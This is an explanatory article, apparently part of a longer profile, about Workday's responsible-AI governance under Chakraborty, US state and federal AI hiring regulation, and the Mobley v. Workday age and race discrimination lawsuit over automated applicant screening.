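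Colorado dropped the impact assessments that Workday favoured but kept public enforcement, as Workday wanted. Its law also covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, according to CFO Dive. That test is broader than "controlling factor" and would be hard for the supermarket to escape. The law's notices and reviews give applicants some of what the four rights-minded members of Chakraborty's committee had asked for. A rejected applicant may find an explanation more directly useful than an assessment in the vendor's files, but an explanation sent to one person is unlikely to reveal that a tool marks down thousands of women.

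The federal government has meanwhile been pushing states to regulate AI less. By December 2025 Congress had passed no law on AI in the workplace, according to *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (2025). President Trump ordered agencies to withhold AI-related funding from states whose laws undermine the funding's purpose, and threatened to override those laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Pivot to Narrower AI Hiring Regulations* (2025). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes an executive order challenging state AI laws and a federal lawsuit against Colorado's original AI law. The Justice Department intervened in the Colorado dispute, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of losing funding and facing lawsuits can make legislators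 cautious.

Technology companies have lobbied for Congress to override state rules, PYMNTS reports. If Congress overrode those rules without replacing them, vendors would get the nationwide uniformity they want, but not the public policy that Chakraborty thought was needed to earn people's trust.

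## How did Chakraborty say a company should govern its own AI?

Chakraborty advised companies to train AI on data whose origin they know, keep people in charge of decisions, and expect the same accuracy from a model as from a payroll run. Chakraborty said little about how anyone would check the results. Workday's legal and compliance staff ran the procedure that its product teams had to follow. Since 2023, the company has been defending a lawsuit alleging that its hiring tools discriminate.

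### Trust and generative AI

In the April 2022 post about trust, Chakraborty listed Workday's six principles for AI: put people first, care about society, act fairly, respect the law, be responsible custodians of data, and always be transparent and accountable. The principles are weak because they are so general that hardly anyone would object to them. A product manager couldn't use them to decide what to do with a tool that saves recruiters a week of reading but gives older applicants lower scores.

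Chakraborty was more specific in a panel discussion at Workday's European conference in Barcelona in November 2023. ChatGPT was about a year old, and Workday was introducing its own generative AI features. Chakraborty spoke of the need to "balance the potential of AI with the responsibility we have towards society", according to The CFO's *Responsible AI?*. Chakraborty thought AI was probably the closest thing to a general problem solver that people had invented, but saw limitations in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One was *model collapse*, in which models quickly get worse when developers train them on the output of other models.

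Chakraborty's keynote at the same conference is their fullest statement on generative AI. The best account is an article that Workday paid to place on TechCentral, a South African technology site, in February 2024. Their main complaint was that developers train models like ChatGPT on huge amounts of text scraped from the internet, and outsiders don't fully know what went in, so the models reflect "all the good and bad of the internet". The problems they listed included bias, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), misinformation, cyberattacks and the environmental cost of so much computing. UNLEASH's *AI regulation is like the movie Everything Everywhere All At Once*, which covered the same speech, adds conflicts over intellectual property. Chakraborty said attempts to fix these problems had so far fallen short.

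Such errors matter more in business software than in casual conversation. "You can't be semi-accurate when you run payroll," Chakraborty said.

Their alternative was "enterprise LLMs", Workday's term for models it trains on data whose source and owner it knows. Chakraborty also recommended *grounding*, which means giving a model trusted records to base its answers on. If an employee asks how much holiday they have left, an ungrounded model might guess from typical company policies, while a grounded one can use the employee's own record. Finally, people should be in control, or "in the driver's seat".

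These precautions are sensible, but Chakraborty overstated what they can do by saying that grounding could "ensure that these models provide truth". A grounded model can still misread a record or use the wrong one, so a company has to measure how often that happens.

Data from a known source can also be unfair. If the supermarket chain's managers rarely hired anyone over 50, a model trained on its hiring records could learn to prefer younger applicants, even if those records met all of Chakraborty's conditions. Chakraborty described bias as a fault of internet data, but in hiring, the employer's own history may be the bigger problem.

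Chakraborty also told the audience that Workday had been "developing AI applications since 2013", two years before they joined the company. They said Workday had more than 40 AI uses in production and processed over 58 million inferences (individual outputs from a model) on an average day. These numbers are evidence of Workday's experience with AI, but not of how accurate its systems were. Chakraborty's examples were fairly low-stakes: suggesting skills for a worker's profile, spotting odd accounting entries and recommending training courses.

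"We treat our AI models the same way we treat everything at Workday," Chakraborty said, meaning with precision and accuracy. That standard suits payroll better than hiring. A tester can compare a payslip with the correct amount, but there is no agreed answer to which of 800 applicants should rank fiftieth. Workday seems to recognise the difference, because it puts AI products through a separate set of reviews.

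### Workday's responsible AI programme

Workday's procedure starts when a product manager has an idea for an AI feature. In *Responsible AI Governance at Workday*, Rich Sauer, the company's chief legal officer, wrote that the manager answers a series of questions about the intended use, and the answers determine its sensitivity level and the guidelines that apply. He wrote that one of the most important guidelines was "to always incorporate human review of any outputs". Depending on the use, the team may also have to meet guidelines on bias, explanation and monitoring. Workday gives customers fact sheets on how it developed and assessed each feature. Sauer's post is undated, but Workday described the same procedure in techUK's *How Workday has built a governance regime for Responsible AI* in November 2024, during Chakraborty's last months at the company.

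According to Workday's later *Responsible AI Practices*, two of the main factors that raise a product's risk level are whether it makes predictions about individual workers and whether it could affect their economic opportunities. The supermarket's applicant-scoring tool does both, so its developers would face stricter requirements. Workday says it reviews each use of AI at least twice, once during development and again before deployment. It refuses some uses altogether, and its *Responsible AI Takes Two* gives intrusive productivity monitoring and biometric surveillance as examples.

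Kelly Trindel, Workday's chief responsible AI officer, oversaw this work. By November 2023 she had been in the job for about two years. She reported to the chief compliance officer, which UNLEASH took to mean that her team was independent of the product teams in Chakraborty's organisation. "High risk doesn't mean we aren't supposed to develop it," Trindel said. She thought high-risk work called for extra care in finding and reducing the risks.

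The separate reporting line matters because a product manager with a deadline has a reason to describe a feature as harmless. Someone outside the product team can challenge the manager's answers without worrying about the launch date. But Trindel's team still worked for the company selling the product, and Sauer does not say whether it could block a release. The team also depended on "champions" elsewhere in the company for technical detail, and TechRadar's *Things are getting a little bit scary* reports that these champions sat on all the product teams.

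Sauer chaired an advisory board above them, whose members included the chief technology officer and the heads of compliance and diversity. According to Sauer, the board approves changes to the programme and advises on novel issues, but Kathy Pham, Workday's vice president of AI, told TechRadar that the executives discuss "every AI use case" at a high level. On Sauer's account, senior executives might never have discussed a hiring tool that looked routine, whereas on Pham's they considered every one. Neither Sauer nor Pham names Chakraborty as a member.

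Workday also brought in Coalfire, a cybersecurity company, to assess the programme against the NIST AI RMF. Workday says the assessment covered 72 controls and confirmed that its governance was robust and its oversight transparent. A control is a rule or check, such as a requirement to record who approved a product. Workday describes Coalfire as having examined how the company manages risk, and does not mention any test of whether a hiring tool scored one group lower than another. A second outside firm, Schellman, certified the programme to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

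### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California on 21 February 2023, six days before the company promoted Chakraborty to co-president. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. He says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50. Another job, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He says he was rejected because Workday's tools learned from biased data and because the personality tests some employers required put people with depression at a disadvantage.

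The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The law firm Seyfarth reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then filed a brief supporting him.

Workday's first defence was that the federal statutes cover only employers and employment agencies, and it was just a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence on 12 July 2024 in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that a third party becomes an agent when an employer delegates a traditional part of its job to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether software or a person does the work. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged such delegation.

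Lin had asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it wouldn't know, so they would have no intent to discriminate. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination. But Lin said the maker of a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

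Under the ruling, a developer may already have legal duties to applicants, even without the new division of responsibilities that Workday wanted from legislators. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated on purpose. The main remaining claim was *disparate impact*, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice significantly disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. Judges must assume at this stage that a plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin did not find that the tools discriminate.

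The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued on 16 May, allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The order covers applications since September 2020 that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending the applicant, if the employer saw the result or the software rejected the person automatically. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard Mobley had to meet a "low bar". As an immediate result, applicants would receive notice of the case and could opt in.

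Workday argued that nobody belonged in the group because its software does not recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin pointed to the company's own description of a tool called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote that someone with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software can't reject anyone by itself.

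Workday also told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. This figure, which news reports often repeat, includes applications that no AI scored.

In July 2025 Lin expanded the case to include applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product from a company that Workday later bought, according to Clearinghouse. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also let Mobley pursue a claim that the software picks up indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

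On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports testimony from a Workday witness that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting product in 2024, which gives an idea of the possible scale. The plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes.

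Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the class action and the other asking Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says its customers choose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

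The lack of an age analysis may be the plaintiffs' biggest difficulty, because a disparate impact claim requires a measurable gap between groups. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation year as a stand-in for age when deciding whom to notify, and an expert might be able to do something similar.

Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The company says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature (112 had and nearly 500 hadn't). But people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections. Comparing how often similar applicants got through with the feature on and with it off would be more informative.

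Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the company denies that they do. Chakraborty does not appear in the 2024 or 2025 order, and the news reports on the case quote the company but not Chakraborty.

### Would the programme catch this kind of harm?

Workday has made the programme part of its defence. In a June 2026 statement that Sellers quotes, the company said, "We rigorously test our products as part of our Responsible AI program." It added that its technology looks only at job qualifications and not at traits such as race, age or disability. That doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact, because a qualification can be a proxy for a trait. A long career suggests age, for example, and a gap in it may suggest illness.

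Chakraborty and Sauer emphasised human review as a safeguard. It would help if software were rejecting people automatically, but it helps less if the score is biased, because the recruiter may never open the low-ranked applications. Workday's fact sheets are for customers, so a rejected applicant is unlikely to see one.

Of the safeguards, fairness testing addresses Mobley's claim most directly. Workday says its developers can run these tests on synthetic data or aggregate samples, and it gives customers "a descriptive summary" where relevant. It leaves employers to test the tools on their own applicants. If an employer never does, perhaps nobody will know how the tools treated those applicants.

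An outsider would need numbers. Suppose 300 of the supermarket's 800 applicants are over 40, and the recruiter reads 50 applications, ten of them from this group. Then about 3% of the older applicants get through, compared with 8% of the younger ones. The gap would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove discrimination, because the younger applicants might have more relevant experience. A published test that compared people with similar experience could help settle whether the screening discriminated by age.

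Even published results could mislead if Workday pooled them across employers. Stanford research that Sellers cites found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out some groups. If a tool favours older applicants at one company and younger ones at another, the combined figures may look fair. Useful results would cover each tool separately and show how much its results varied between employers.

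The lawsuit is an imperfect test of the programme, partly because some of Mobley's applications predate Trindel, who took her job around 2021. Workday also says two companies built the three disputed features, so at least one feature came from outside Workday. A questionnaire that a product manager answers at the idea stage can't shape a product another company has already designed, although a later review might find problems with it.

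### Limits on AI agents in 2026

Workday has kept most of this system since Chakraborty retired. In August 2026, its *Responsible AI Practices* page still included risk levels, fact sheets and the NIST framework. But Workday has narrowed its wording on human review. In the November 2024 account, it said that people should always review "any outputs" of its AI, while the 2026 page says that people should make the final decision on "critical decisions".

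The narrower promise is easier to keep now that Workday sells AI agents. A person can check a job description that a model drafted, but an agent that takes twenty steps to correct a payroll problem would save little time if someone had to approve each step. The company has to decide in advance what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask. Bhusri, Chakraborty's former colleague and now chief executive, said in October 2026 that everything AI does "must have the right guardrails", according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also reported the company's warning about "lawless" agents. This approach is close to Chakraborty's idea of keeping people in the driver's seat, but it depends more on limits that people set beforehand and less on their checking the results.

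Workday has also begun offering Agent Passport to some customers. A notice beside Sauer's post describes it as a signed record of what an agent "was tested for, by whom, and to what standard". If a similar record for applicant-scoring tools included the test results, it would give employers much of what they need to judge Workday's fairness testing. Workday offers the passport to its customers' IT teams, and the notice does not mention the people whose pay or job applications an agent might handle.
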